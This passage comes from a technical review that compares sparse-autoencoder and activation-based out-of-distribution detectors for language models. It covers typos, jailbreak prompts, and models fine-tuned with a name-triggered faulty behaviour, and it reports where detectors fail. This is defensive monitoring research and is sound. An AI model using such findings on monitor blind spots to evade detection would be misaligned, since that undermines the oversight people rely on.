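Suppose a token has twice the median reconstruction error and three active features. The first is active 90% of the time and has strength 2, the second is active 50% of the time with strength 1, and the third is active 1% of the time with strength 1.5. The score is 2 − 4.4 + 0 + 6.9 = 4.5. The rare feature raises the score the most, and the very common one lowers it.

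The weights come from a probability model in which each feature i is active independently with probability pᵢ. An active feature adds −log pᵢ to the negative log-probability of the whole pattern, and an inactive one adds −log(1 − pᵢ), so turning feature i on raises the total by log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]. If zᵢ were 1 for active features and 0 for the rest, the second term would equal the negative log-probability of the pattern, apart from a constant.

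The actual score differs from this model in two ways. It uses the strengths instead of ones and zeros, so ten rare features at strength 0.1 add no more than one at strength 1. Features for related concepts also tend to be active together, so a text about an obscure sport might activate a dozen rare features and receive a high score for a single unusual topic.

### Typos in a small model

The cleanest evidence comes from the small model that Suresh and colleagues trained only on typo-free children's stories. It uses a smaller version of GPT-2's design and reads text one character at a time, so a typo cannot change how a word splits into tokens. The researchers created typos by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing capitalization. None of these changes the length of the text, so length cannot explain the results.

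One experiment used 50 stories, with 50 versions of the typos at each typo rate, and counted the distinct features active anywhere in a story at layer 6. The count rose almost in proportion to the typo rate, and with a typo in every word it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text. However, the count measures the variety of features across the whole story. Typos produce many different odd letter sequences, so it could rise even if each token activated no more features than in clean text.

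The energy score also rose for other kinds of unfamiliar text. The averages at layer 6 were as follows:

| Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|
| Clean stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Shakespeare scored higher than modern poetry, as expected for a model trained on simple modern English, but the scores of individual texts overlapped. Many stories with typos in 20% of their words scored within the normal range, although the energy score still separated them from clean stories somewhat better than the Mahalanobis distance did.

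It is unclear which term of the score produces these differences. Suresh and colleagues intended the two terms to have a similar scale. But if s is in the same units as the numerator, the first term is about 1 for a typical token, and nearly all of the 527.9 comes from the features. If s is an average over the 512 coordinates of the small model's activations, the first term is about 512, and nearly all of the score comes from reconstruction error. Recording the two terms separately would show whether one dominates the score.

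A fine-tuning experiment gives some independent support for the score. Suresh and colleagues sorted stories with typos into ten groups by energy, fine-tuned a copy of the small model on each group, and measured each copy's loss on new stories with typos. Training on stories from the top 30% gave a loss more than 3% lower than training on the bottom 10%. High-energy stories therefore improved the model slightly more on text with typos, which fits the idea that they were less like its original training data.

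### Typos in larger models

For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues computed the features from layer 19. The mean energy of children's stories rose from 771.8 without typos to 858.9 with typos in 80% of words. The scores of stories with and without typos overlapped more than they did for the small model, probably because Llama's training data contained many typos.

In the MMLU test, typos in 5% of words lowered Llama's accuracy by 15.7 points. As the typo rate rose, the feature count rose and accuracy fell. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect, dropped from 82.1% accuracy to 74.9% with typos in 5% of words, and to 68.8% with typos in 75%.

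The size of these drops may depend partly on memorization. The researchers repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions that models have already seen. With typos in 75% of words, Llama's accuracy fell 7.4 points, from 53.7% to 46.3%. It lost more than twice as much on the original MMLU with typos in only 5% of words. At the 75% rate, GPT-4o mini lost 5.8 points on MMLU-CF and 13.3 on MMLU. If the models had memorized some MMLU questions, typos could have interfered with recall as well as understanding. But on MMLU-CF, accuracy still fell and Llama's feature count rose by about 10%, so memorization cannot be the whole explanation.

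These results do not show that the extra features cause the errors. More typos both raise the feature count and lower accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A more informative test would compare questions with the same number of typos and check whether Llama fails more often on those that activate more features. Using the feature count for detection also requires this kind of evidence, because a detector has to assess single requests, not averages over a benchmark.

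### Feature counts on code and noise

A separate study suggests that the feature count rises only slightly for moderately unfamiliar text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, counted active features in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and in Google's Gemma-2B. They used 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens for each kind of input. The table gives the mean count, with the standard deviation in brackets:

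| Input | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| English web text | 52.0 (17.7) | 60.3 (16.5) |
| Computer code | 60.0 (19.3) | 64.3 (22.6) |
| Random tokens | 78.9 (23.6) | 78.3 (93.7) |

For both models, the average count for code is less than half a standard deviation above the average for English, so a threshold on the count would miss most code or flag a lot of ordinary English. Random tokens differ more from English, but perplexity would also detect them easily.

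Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest flagging any input with more than 500 active features, since the highest count for English in Gemma-2B was 237. They expect the rule to catch all violations of the normal sparsity with almost no false positives. But it would miss most random input. The random inputs to Gemma-2B averaged 78.3 active features, so at most 16% of them can have exceeded 500. In GPT-2 Small, the highest count for random input was 419, so the rule would have flagged none of it.

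Their results also show that the definition of reconstruction error matters. They replaced Gemma-2B's activations with the SAE's approximations and measured how much the model's loss changed. The loss changed by 0.50 bits on English but only 0.14 bits on random tokens. The substitution made little difference on random tokens because the model could not predict them even with its original activations, not because the reconstruction was better. A detector that used this change in loss would rate noise as more normal than English. The energy score avoids this particular problem because it compares the activations directly.

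*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that unfamiliar inputs activate more features. Jin, Yin and colleagues found that a model's last hidden state, the final layer's activation for the last token, becomes sparser on harder questions. They measured sparsity as the share of the activation's squared length that comes from the largest 10% of its coordinates. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share rose steadily over the five difficulty levels of a set of maths problems. It also rose in other tests when they added wrong answer options, lengthened the context, or supplied text that contradicted what the model had learned.

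Both findings can be true, because an activation with few large coordinates may still take many SAE features to reconstruct. Suppose an SAE has two features, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Reconstructing the activation (1, 0) takes both features even though it has only one non-zero coordinate, while (0.71, 0.71) has two and takes only the first feature. The findings also come from different layers. Jin and colleagues found the effect mainly in the final layer, with little change in earlier ones, while the SAE results come from layers before the last. Jin and colleagues describe their effect as noisy for individual inputs, so it would probably make a weak detector by itself.

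### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. One example is a harmful request disguised as a scene for a play. Suresh and colleagues tested whether SAE features distinguish the jailbreaks that work from those that fail. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 prompts from a public collection, and another language model graded the answers. Llama complied with 4,571 of the prompts.

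They then looked at the features active on the last token of each prompt and selected the 100 that correlated most with success. On average, a successful jailbreak activated 10.2 of these and a failed one 5.3. The selection guarantees some of this difference, because the features were chosen for their correlation with success. Such features may also transfer poorly to new data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. Good features existed, but the standard search method failed to find ones that worked across domains.

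The total feature count was also higher for successful jailbreaks, and it is better evidence because it involves no such selection. But the two groups overlapped considerably. Suresh and colleagues classified the prompts by their number of extra features, using a one-class support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary around normal examples. It classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly, compared with 54% for always guessing "failed".

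Every prompt in this test was a jailbreak attempt, whereas most prompts that a chatbot receives are harmless. Even a perfect result would therefore not tell an operator the main thing they need to know in practice, which is how often the detector would flag harmless requests, especially unusual ones.

Suresh and colleagues also used the features to fine-tune Llama, so that successful jailbreaks produced feature strengths closer to the average for failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%, and accuracy on MMLU barely changed. This defence could work whatever made the jailbreaks succeed, because it moves their activations towards those of prompts that the model already refused. The result therefore does not prove that the jailbreaks succeeded because they were OOD.

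A second fine-tuning experiment raises the same doubt. It aligned the features of error-filled speech transcripts with those of the correct text, and the share of exactly correct answers to questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But the share also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the correct text, so most of the improvement was not specific to unusual input.

### Scoring the path through the layers

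The energy score examines one layer at a time. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson instead score how the features in one layer lead to the features in the next. Their aim is to keep an assistant within a chosen domain, so the reference set is a sample of requests or texts from that domain. They use two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a ready-made SAE for each layer. The detector prepares each text in four steps:

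1. Run the text through the model and record the activations after each layer.
2. Encode them with that layer's SAE, which has about 16,000 features, and average each feature's strength over all tokens.
3. Remove features that are common in all kinds of text.
4. Keep the ten strongest remaining features in each layer and discard their exact strengths.

Each text then consists of ten features per layer. From the reference set, the detector counts C(i, j), the number of texts in which feature i is in the top ten at one layer and feature j is in the top ten at the next. N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over all j. The estimated probability that i leads to j is

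p(j | i) = [C(i, j) + α] / [N(i) + αD]

where D is the number of features and α is a small constant that prevents probabilities of zero. Two neighbouring layers have 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of active features. The detector averages −log p(j | i) over these pairs and then over all neighbouring layers. This is a first-order Markov model, in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before. The steps here run through the layers of the model and not through the words of the text.

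Suppose feature i is in the top ten for 200 reference texts. Each of them has ten features in the next layer, so N(i) = 2,000. If D is 16,384 and α is 0.01, the possible cases are as follows:

| Case | Probability | Contribution, −log p |
|---|---|---|
| i is familiar, and j followed it in 150 texts | 0.069 | 2.7 |
| i is familiar, but j never followed it | 0.0000046 | 12.3 |
| i never appeared in the reference set | 0.000061 | 9.7 |

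The last row shows an odd property of the formula. A feature that never appeared in the reference set has N(i) = 0, so every next feature has probability 1/D, which is higher than the probability of a new step from a familiar feature. A text with familiar features in new combinations can therefore score higher than a text whose features are all new. Both score well above a normal text, but the order matters if an operator ranks texts by how unusual they are.

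Transitions between layers seem to add information. Shaheen and Mendelson first tried simpler detectors that only checked which features or sequences of features had occurred in the reference set. The average AUROC was 0.845 for single features, 0.916 for pairs from neighbouring layers, and 0.913 for sequences over three layers. On a set of news articles, the Markov model scored 0.919, slightly better than two more complex models of the layer sequence, which scored 0.912 and 0.910. Most of the useful signal is apparently in the transition from one layer to the next.

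When the 32 largest coordinates of each activation replaced the SAE features, the method's AUROC on the news articles fell to 0.753. This supports using SAEs in this method, but it does not show that raw activations are less informative in general, because keeping only the positions of the largest coordinates discards most of each activation. The Mahalanobis distance uses the whole activation.

The method did worst on CLINC150, which has 150 types of request, with an AUROC of 0.739 for the smaller model and 0.836 for the larger one. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the SAE features are too coarse to distinguish so many specific requests. A reference set that covers 150 topics also contains many transitions, so a new request is more likely to resemble some of them. Shaheen and Mendelson take the larger model's better result as a sign that greater capacity helps, but the larger model did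 worse than the smaller one on the other two sets of assistant requests and on the news articles.

The detector's decisions can be explained through the active SAE features, many of which have published descriptions. With business news as the reference set, the detector accepted a technology article about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss. The active features concerned acquisitions and financial results, so the article did resemble business news. But with technology news as the reference set, the explanation for an article about Microsoft's messaging software included a seemingly unrelated feature, described as electron interactions and superconductivity.

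Shaheen and Mendelson also chose the wrong transitions for these explanations. They wanted to show why certain OOD articles had low scores, but they list the transitions with the highest −log p, which raise the score most. Those transitions help explain why a text was flagged, whereas an explanation of why a text passed should list the transitions that were common in the reference set.

### New to the SAE or new to the model

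An SAE has its own training data, which may differ from the language model's. A text can therefore score high because it is unlike the SAE's training data, even if the language model was trained on many similar texts. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, measured this effect using two SAEs trained for the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The two SAEs had the same size and settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens.

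On chat data, the SAE trained on the Pile activated an average of 75 features per token, while the one trained on chat activated 57. The language model and its activations were the same, so the 32% difference came entirely from the SAEs. Suresh and colleagues found a similar increase when every word had a typo, although they counted distinct features per story rather than features per token. The Pile SAE was also worse at reconstructing the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless instructions. It needed more than 32 features to reconstruct this direction better than the chat SAE did with one.

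These results come from one small model and a single SAE for each dataset, but they affect how to interpret the scores for Llama. Suresh and colleagues trained the small model and its SAE on the same stories, so a text that was new to one was new to the other. Llama's SAE was trained only on LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Llama was trained on a far broader corpus, so a text could be new to the SAE but familiar to Llama. Comparing the same stories with and without typos removes part of this problem by keeping the topic constant. A high score for a legal contract or a poem would be harder to interpret.

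The Kenyan news service could run into this problem with questions in Swahili. If its SAE was trained mostly on English conversations, Swahili might activate many rare features and produce a high reconstruction error, even if the language model handled it well. The service could compare the SAE score with the language model's perplexity and accuracy on Swahili questions. A high SAE score with normal perplexity and good answers would suggest that the SAE's training data had too little Swahili.

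The dependence on training data can also be useful. If a deployer trains an SAE on the reference set, inputs that are new to the SAE are OOD in the intended sense. Training one may take less data than usual. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens and very close to the full result with 25 million. But even 5 million tokens is 100,000 requests of 50 tokens each. A deployer with less data could keep a published SAE and recalculate only the typical error s and the frequencies pᵢ on its own requests. Features common in its service would then no longer count as rare.

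### Different runs and different kinds of SAE

Two SAEs can also differ when trained on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the encoders and decoders both gave the same pairing with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. The features that were active least often were the least likely to be shared.

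Features that change between training runs could be a problem for the energy score, which gives the largest weights to rare features. However, Suresh and colleagues repeated their experiments on the small model with three other random starts and found almost the same distributions of scores. This is probably because different SAEs divide the same space of activations in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that recur from run to run. The total error and the amount of rare activity can then stay similar even though the individual features change.

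Even if two SAEs give scores with the same average and spread, they could rank the texts differently, and one might flag a text near the threshold that the other does not. A tester can check this by scoring the same texts with both SAEs and correlating the scores.

Explanations depend more heavily on the particular SAE. A feature that explains a flag in one SAE may have no counterpart in another, and a table of layer transitions is useless once someone replaces the SAEs it refers to. More training data makes individual features more reproducible, but slowly. In one of the comparisons by Ghosh and colleagues, an SAE for Gemma 2 trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with the one trained on 500 million, and an SAE trained on 50 million shared 29%. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that individual features are reliable.

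The feature count also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Instead of an L1 penalty, many recent SAEs use a top-k rule, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so the count cannot exceed k whatever the input. Suresh and colleagues therefore used only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that L1-trained SAEs also share more features between runs than top-k SAEs do. But *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) warns that the L1 penalty is only a loose substitute for counting features and can leave many more active than the reconstruction requires. The count from such an SAE is thus not the shortest possible description of an activation.

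A top-k SAE can still be the basis of a detector, as in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The reconstruction error can still rise and the k active features can still be unusual ones, so either the error or the choice of features can serve as a score, though the number of features cannot because it is fixed at k. The layer-transition method keeps exactly ten features per layer, so it does not need a variable count.

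## Comparing the three kinds of score on the same texts

Suresh and colleagues write that entropy and the Mahalanobis distance may have been "sufficient for small networks trained on limited, static datasets", but that models trained on trillions of tokens need the fuller description of their activations that SAEs provide. A fair test of this claim would apply a good version of each of the three kinds of score to the same texts, using a large model. Each of the available comparisons does part of this.

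### The test behind the claim

Suresh and colleagues scored children's stories with and without typos in three ways and trained a linear classifier on each score to tell the two groups apart. With only one number as input, such a classifier can do no more than choose which direction counts as unusual, so the results are in effect the AUROCs of the scores themselves:

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
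|---|---|---|
| SAE energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The paper does not name the model where it gives these figures, but it appears to be the toy version of GPT-2 used in the neighbouring tests. That model is a small network with a fixed training set, the kind for which the older scores were supposed to be sufficient. The SAE score did best in a setting where the claim implies it is unnecessary, and the experiment gives no evidence about large models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports average energy scores but no entropy or Mahalanobis scores to compare them with.

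Entropy is also a poor stand-in for the loss-based scores, because it measures how unsure the model is about the next character, not how improbable the actual next character is. A model that has seen only correct spelling may be nearly certain which letter comes next. If the text has a different letter there, the entropy is still low, but the loss is very high. Suppose a word and the space after it take five characters, a normal character has a loss of 0.6, and a mistyped one has a loss of 8. With a typo in every fifth word, one character in 25 is wrong, and the average loss rises from 0.6 to about 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that perplexity would have been much harder to beat.

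Suresh and colleagues also measured the correlations between the scores. The energy score's correlation with the Mahalanobis distance was −0.07 at 20% typos and 0.66 at 80%, and its correlation with entropy was 0.09 at 20% and 0.43 at 80%. They take the weak agreement as a sign that the energy score is distinctive.

Two scores that both separate clean stories from stories with typos will be correlated across the whole set, even if they are unrelated within each group. If half the stories had typos and each score were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the AUROCs alone would imply correlations between energy and entropy of 0.07 and 0.44, almost exactly the measured values. For energy and the Mahalanobis distance, they would imply 0.24 and 0.75, which are higher than the measured values. Among stories of the same kind, these two scores therefore seem to disagree more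 often than chance would predict.

If so, a weighted sum of the two could work better than either. Under the same assumptions, the best sum would have an AUROC of about 0.93 at 20% typos, compared with 0.815 for energy alone. The 0.93 is only a calculation, but testing it would take little compute because both scores use the same activations.

The energy score also did best at choosing training examples when Suresh and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiment with the other two scores. When they sorted the stories by energy, training on the highest-scoring tenth gave a loss 2.9% lower than training on the lowest-scoring tenth. The difference was 1.6% with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% with entropy. Each percentage is relative to that score's own lowest tenth, so the percentages measure how well each score ordered the stories by usefulness, not how well the fine-tuned models compared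 with each other. An example can also be useful for training without being easy to detect as out-of-distribution.

At 80% typos, the choice of layer hardly affected the energy score's decisions. Decisions from any two of the eight layers had a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But detection is so easy at that rate that any accurate layers would make nearly the same decisions, so the same check at 20% typos would be more informative.

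### Layer transitions against the likelihood ratio

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* compares an SAE score with a strong loss-based score on larger models. Shaheen and Mendelson tested their layer-transition score against the likelihood ratio on both sizes of Gemma 2. The AUROCs were as follows, with a range where there were four separate tests:

| Normal texts | OOD texts | SAE, 2B | SAE, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
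|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review extracts (SST-2) | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| One subject from AG News | The other three subjects | 0.88–0.98 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.73–0.79 |
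| Assistant requests (ROSTD) | Requests it does not cover | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| Five types of request (SNIPS) | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| 150 types of request (CLINC150) | Requests of other types | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

The ratio did best on every far-OOD test, and its lead would matter more in practice than you would expect from the AUROCs. With the 2B model and thresholds set to catch 95% of the full film reviews, the SAE score wrongly flagged 62.4% of the newsgroup posts, while the ratio wrongly flagged 0.7%. On the RTE sentence pairs, the two AUROCs differ by only 0.014, but the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.642 for the SAE score and 0.995 for the ratio.

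On AG News, a collection of short news items about world affairs, sport, business and technology, the SAE score did best for every subject and both models. In the best case with the 2B model, it flagged only 3% of normal items while catching 95% of the others, compared with 68% for the ratio. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning on one subject also teaches a model how all items in the collection are written. The loss then falls on the other subjects too, so the ratio differs less between subjects. When the OOD texts come from a different collection, the same effect helps the ratio, because the fine-tuned model has learned a format that those texts lack.

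However, these results may understate how well the ratio can perform. On all three sets of assistant requests, its AUROCs were lower than those Zhang and colleagues reported with Llama 2 7B. The different model could explain this, but so could less effective fine-tuning, which would also make the SAE score look better relative to the ratio on AG News.

On CLINC150, the better score depends on the measure. The ratio had the higher AUROC with both models, but with the 9B model, the SAE score had the larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.728 against 0.630). It also flagged fewer normal requests when catching 95% of the OOD ones (48.3% against 64.4%). An operator who needs high recall might therefore prefer the SAE score, although even that score flags nearly half of normal requests. For the 2B model, the paper gives the SAE score a precision-recall area of 0.013, which is hard to reconcile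 with its AUROC of 0.739 and is probably an error.

The comparison doesn't include a distance-based score. The version of the layer-transition method that used raw activations is not a substitute, because it discarded most of each activation. It reached 0.753 on AG News, against 0.912 for SAE features with the same sequence model, but a Mahalanobis distance could have done much better. The SAE score's lead over the ratio on AG News may therefore come from using activations rather than output probabilities, and not from SAEs in particular.

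Results from separate studies give some reason to suspect this. Barkley and colleagues reached 0.903 on CLINC150 with a plain Mahalanobis distance on Qwen3 4B, while the SAE score reached 0.836 on the much larger Gemma 2 9B. The models differ, and the test data may too, so this comparison does not replace a direct test.

### Models that switch between two ways of answering

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared SAE features with distances between raw activations. They wanted to detect when a model produces an answer in an abnormal way, even if the prompt looks ordinary. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a character from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned a character from another, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic,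 sentiment, and questions about city populations.

The reference set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with other names from both groups. All the test prompts were therefore OOD in both difficulty and names, and the detector had to pick out those on which the model used the faulty rule. Each group had 16 names because an earlier version of the datasets, with one name per group, let detectors succeed by recognizing "Alice". With more names, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

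Johnston and colleagues tested two scores on raw activations, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. They also tested two scores on the features of top-k SAEs. One counts the active features that never appeared in the reference set, which can vary even though the total number of active features is fixed. The other is a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent. They tested SAEs only on Llama, with these AUROCs after combining the layers:

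| Task | Raw, Mahalanobis | Raw, local outlier factor | SAE, new features | SAE, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.481 | 0.486 |
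| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.454 | 0.432 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.496 | 0.483 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.508 |
| Science questions | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.455 | 0.393 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.737 | 0.729 |

All four scores were excellent on arithmetic and close to chance on everything else. The local outlier factor has the best average, but its lead comes from the last three tasks, on which Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was no abnormal behaviour to detect. Without those tasks, the averages are 0.857 for the raw Mahalanobis distance, 0.846 for new SAE features, and 0.843 for each of the other two. On this evidence, SAE features neither help nor hurt detection.

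SAEs had an advantage at single layers. On subtraction, for example, the AUROC averaged over individual layers was 0.993 for new SAE features and 0.907 for the raw Mahalanobis distance, and the other arithmetic tasks showed the same pattern. But Johnston and colleagues had SAEs for fewer layers, so the two averages cover different parts of the model. Combining the layers removed almost all of the difference.

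The AUROCs of the new-feature count and the raw Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors make the same distinctions. The correlation shows that the two scores work on the same tasks, but they may not flag the same prompts. AUROCs were near 1.0 on half the tasks and near 0.5 on the other half, so almost any two scores that work only on arithmetic would have highly correlated AUROCs. The correlations in the typo experiment were between scores for individual stories, so they do not conflict with this one.

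The choice of model mattered more than the choice of score. On questions about populations, the local outlier factor reached 0.987 on Mistral but only 0.581 on Llama. The correct answers to those questions also shifted unintentionally, from almost all "true" in the easy set to almost all "false" in the hard one. On sentiment, a cleaner example of failure, no score in the table exceeded 0.541, even though Llama had learned clearly different behaviour for the two groups. A method that estimates how changes inside the model would affect a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) reached 0.741.

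A detector that succeeded in this experiment would not necessarily find wrong answers. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the new-feature count separated the two groups about as well in those cases (0.747) as when the answers differed (0.715). The count therefore reflects the change of mode, or still partly the names, so an operator would have to check the answer separately.

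The SAEs were trained on the base models, before the fine-tuning that taught the models the faulty rules. They may therefore have lacked features for the new behaviour, which would lower the SAE scores' performance. Reconstruction error might have captured what those features missed, but neither SAE score includes it. A larger gain came from giving a detector the unlabelled test prompts in advance. One such method, based on directions in which the test activations vary more than the reference activations, raised Llama's average from 0.741 to 0.791 without any SAE.

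### SAE features in ordinary classifiers

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot add information and can help only by making the relevant information easier to find. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features help probes in this way. A probe learns from labelled examples of both classes, whereas an OOD detector learns only from normal texts. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about OOD detection, but they cover a far wider range of data than any of the detector comparisons.

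The main experiments compared probes on SAE features with five standard methods on raw activations, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and the activations of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, the method that did best on validation data was then measured on test data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average AUROC. An SAE probe did best on the validation data for only 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

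Eight further datasets tested covariate shift, for example by translating the test prompts into another language. Logistic regression on raw activations generally performed better than the SAE probe on these datasets. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

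A classifier needs features that stay the same when the language changes, but a detector could use that change to recognize the new language. Poor transfer from English to French therefore does not imply poor detection of French. However, an SAE-based detector may also flag harmless translations, such as the Swahili questions in the earlier example.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make SAEs look useful. They let the SAE probe use features from every token in a prompt, while the standard methods used only the last token. The SAE probe outperformed the standard methods on 19.6% of the datasets. When they added a standard probe that takes a learned weighted average over all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. The same concern applies to the typo experiment, where entropy was the only loss-based score, and to the Gemma 2 experiment, which had no distance-based score.

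### Detectors for images

Researchers have compared SAE scores with a wider range of established detectors on images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces SAID, a method for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. SAID computes the cosine similarity between an image's SAE features and the average features of its predicted class, then averages this over several layers. On a vision transformer, whose design is similar to a language model's, SAID's average AUROC over eight OOD datasets was 0.924. The best competing method, the Mahalanobis distance, reached 0.894.

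The improvement was mostly on images very unlike the photographs, such as textures (0.953 against 0.893) and handwritten digits (0.986 against 0.938). On the two near-OOD datasets, SAID and the relative Mahalanobis distance scored within 0.001 of each other. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, SAID averaged 0.896 and the best competitor averaged 0.893, but the competitor accepted slightly fewer OOD images at the usual threshold.

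Some of SAID's advantage comes from using several layers. When the researchers gave a nearest-neighbour detector the raw activations of the same intermediate layers, it improved more than SAID did, although they report that SAID remained ahead overall.

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) provides a closer comparison because its SAE uses only the final layer. Its score compares how an image's activity is spread across the most important features of its predicted class with the average for that class. On the same type of vision transformer, the score's AUROC was 0.873, against 0.876 for the relative Mahalanobis distance. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, it wrongly accepted 41.0% of OOD images, against 43.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. On another architecture, the Swin Transformer, it did worse on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.860 against 0.884.

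The two papers share five OOD datasets. On these, SAID averaged 0.889 and the relative Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.875 in the same experiments. Most of the difference came from the textures, which fits the idea that much of the gain comes from early layers, since these respond to simple visual patterns. It is uncertain whether the early layers of a language model would help in the same way.

### The evidence side by side

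The SAE energy score won on a tiny model with a fixed training set. On models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, SAE scores won some tests, lost others and often tied. These results do not support the idea that older scores suit small networks and SAE scores suit large ones. All the reference sets were narrow, so none of the studies tested which score best detects text unlike a large model's whole pretraining corpus.

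| Study | Model | Reference set | Baselines | Best score | What the design cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Apparently the toy GPT-2, 25 million parameters | Children's stories without typos | Entropy, Mahalanobis | SAE energy | Whether SAEs do better on large models, or better than perplexity |
| *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Newsgroup posts, news on one subject, or assistant requests | Likelihood ratio | Ratio on far-OOD texts and, by AUROC, on requests; SAE on news | Whether SAEs do better than distances between raw activations |
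| Johnston and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B for the SAE tests | Easy questions with Alice-like names | Mahalanobis, local outlier factor | Practically a tie | How SAEs trained on the fine-tuned model would do |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B for the main tests | None; labelled examples of both classes | Five standard classifiers on raw activations | Raw activations | How the features perform when only normal texts are available |
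| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Vision transformer, ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | Seven detectors, including Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours | SAE, narrowly on ResNet-50 | How much of the gain comes from SAEs and how much from extra layers; results on text |
| Oh and colleagues | Vision transformer, Swin Transformer | ImageNet photographs | Twelve or so detectors, including relative Mahalanobis | Mixed on the vision transformer; relative Mahalanobis on Swin | Results on text |

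## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A working detector needs a threshold, and a good test result means little if the tester chose that threshold with the answers in view.

### A threshold from normal texts alone

The basic method needs only normal texts that were not used to fit the detector. The tester scores them and sets the threshold so that a chosen share scores above it. Feng and colleagues use 2,160 safe conversations from the same source as their training data, and let 1% of them, or about 22, exceed the threshold. This fixes the false positive rate in advance, but recall still depends on which OOD texts the detector encounters.

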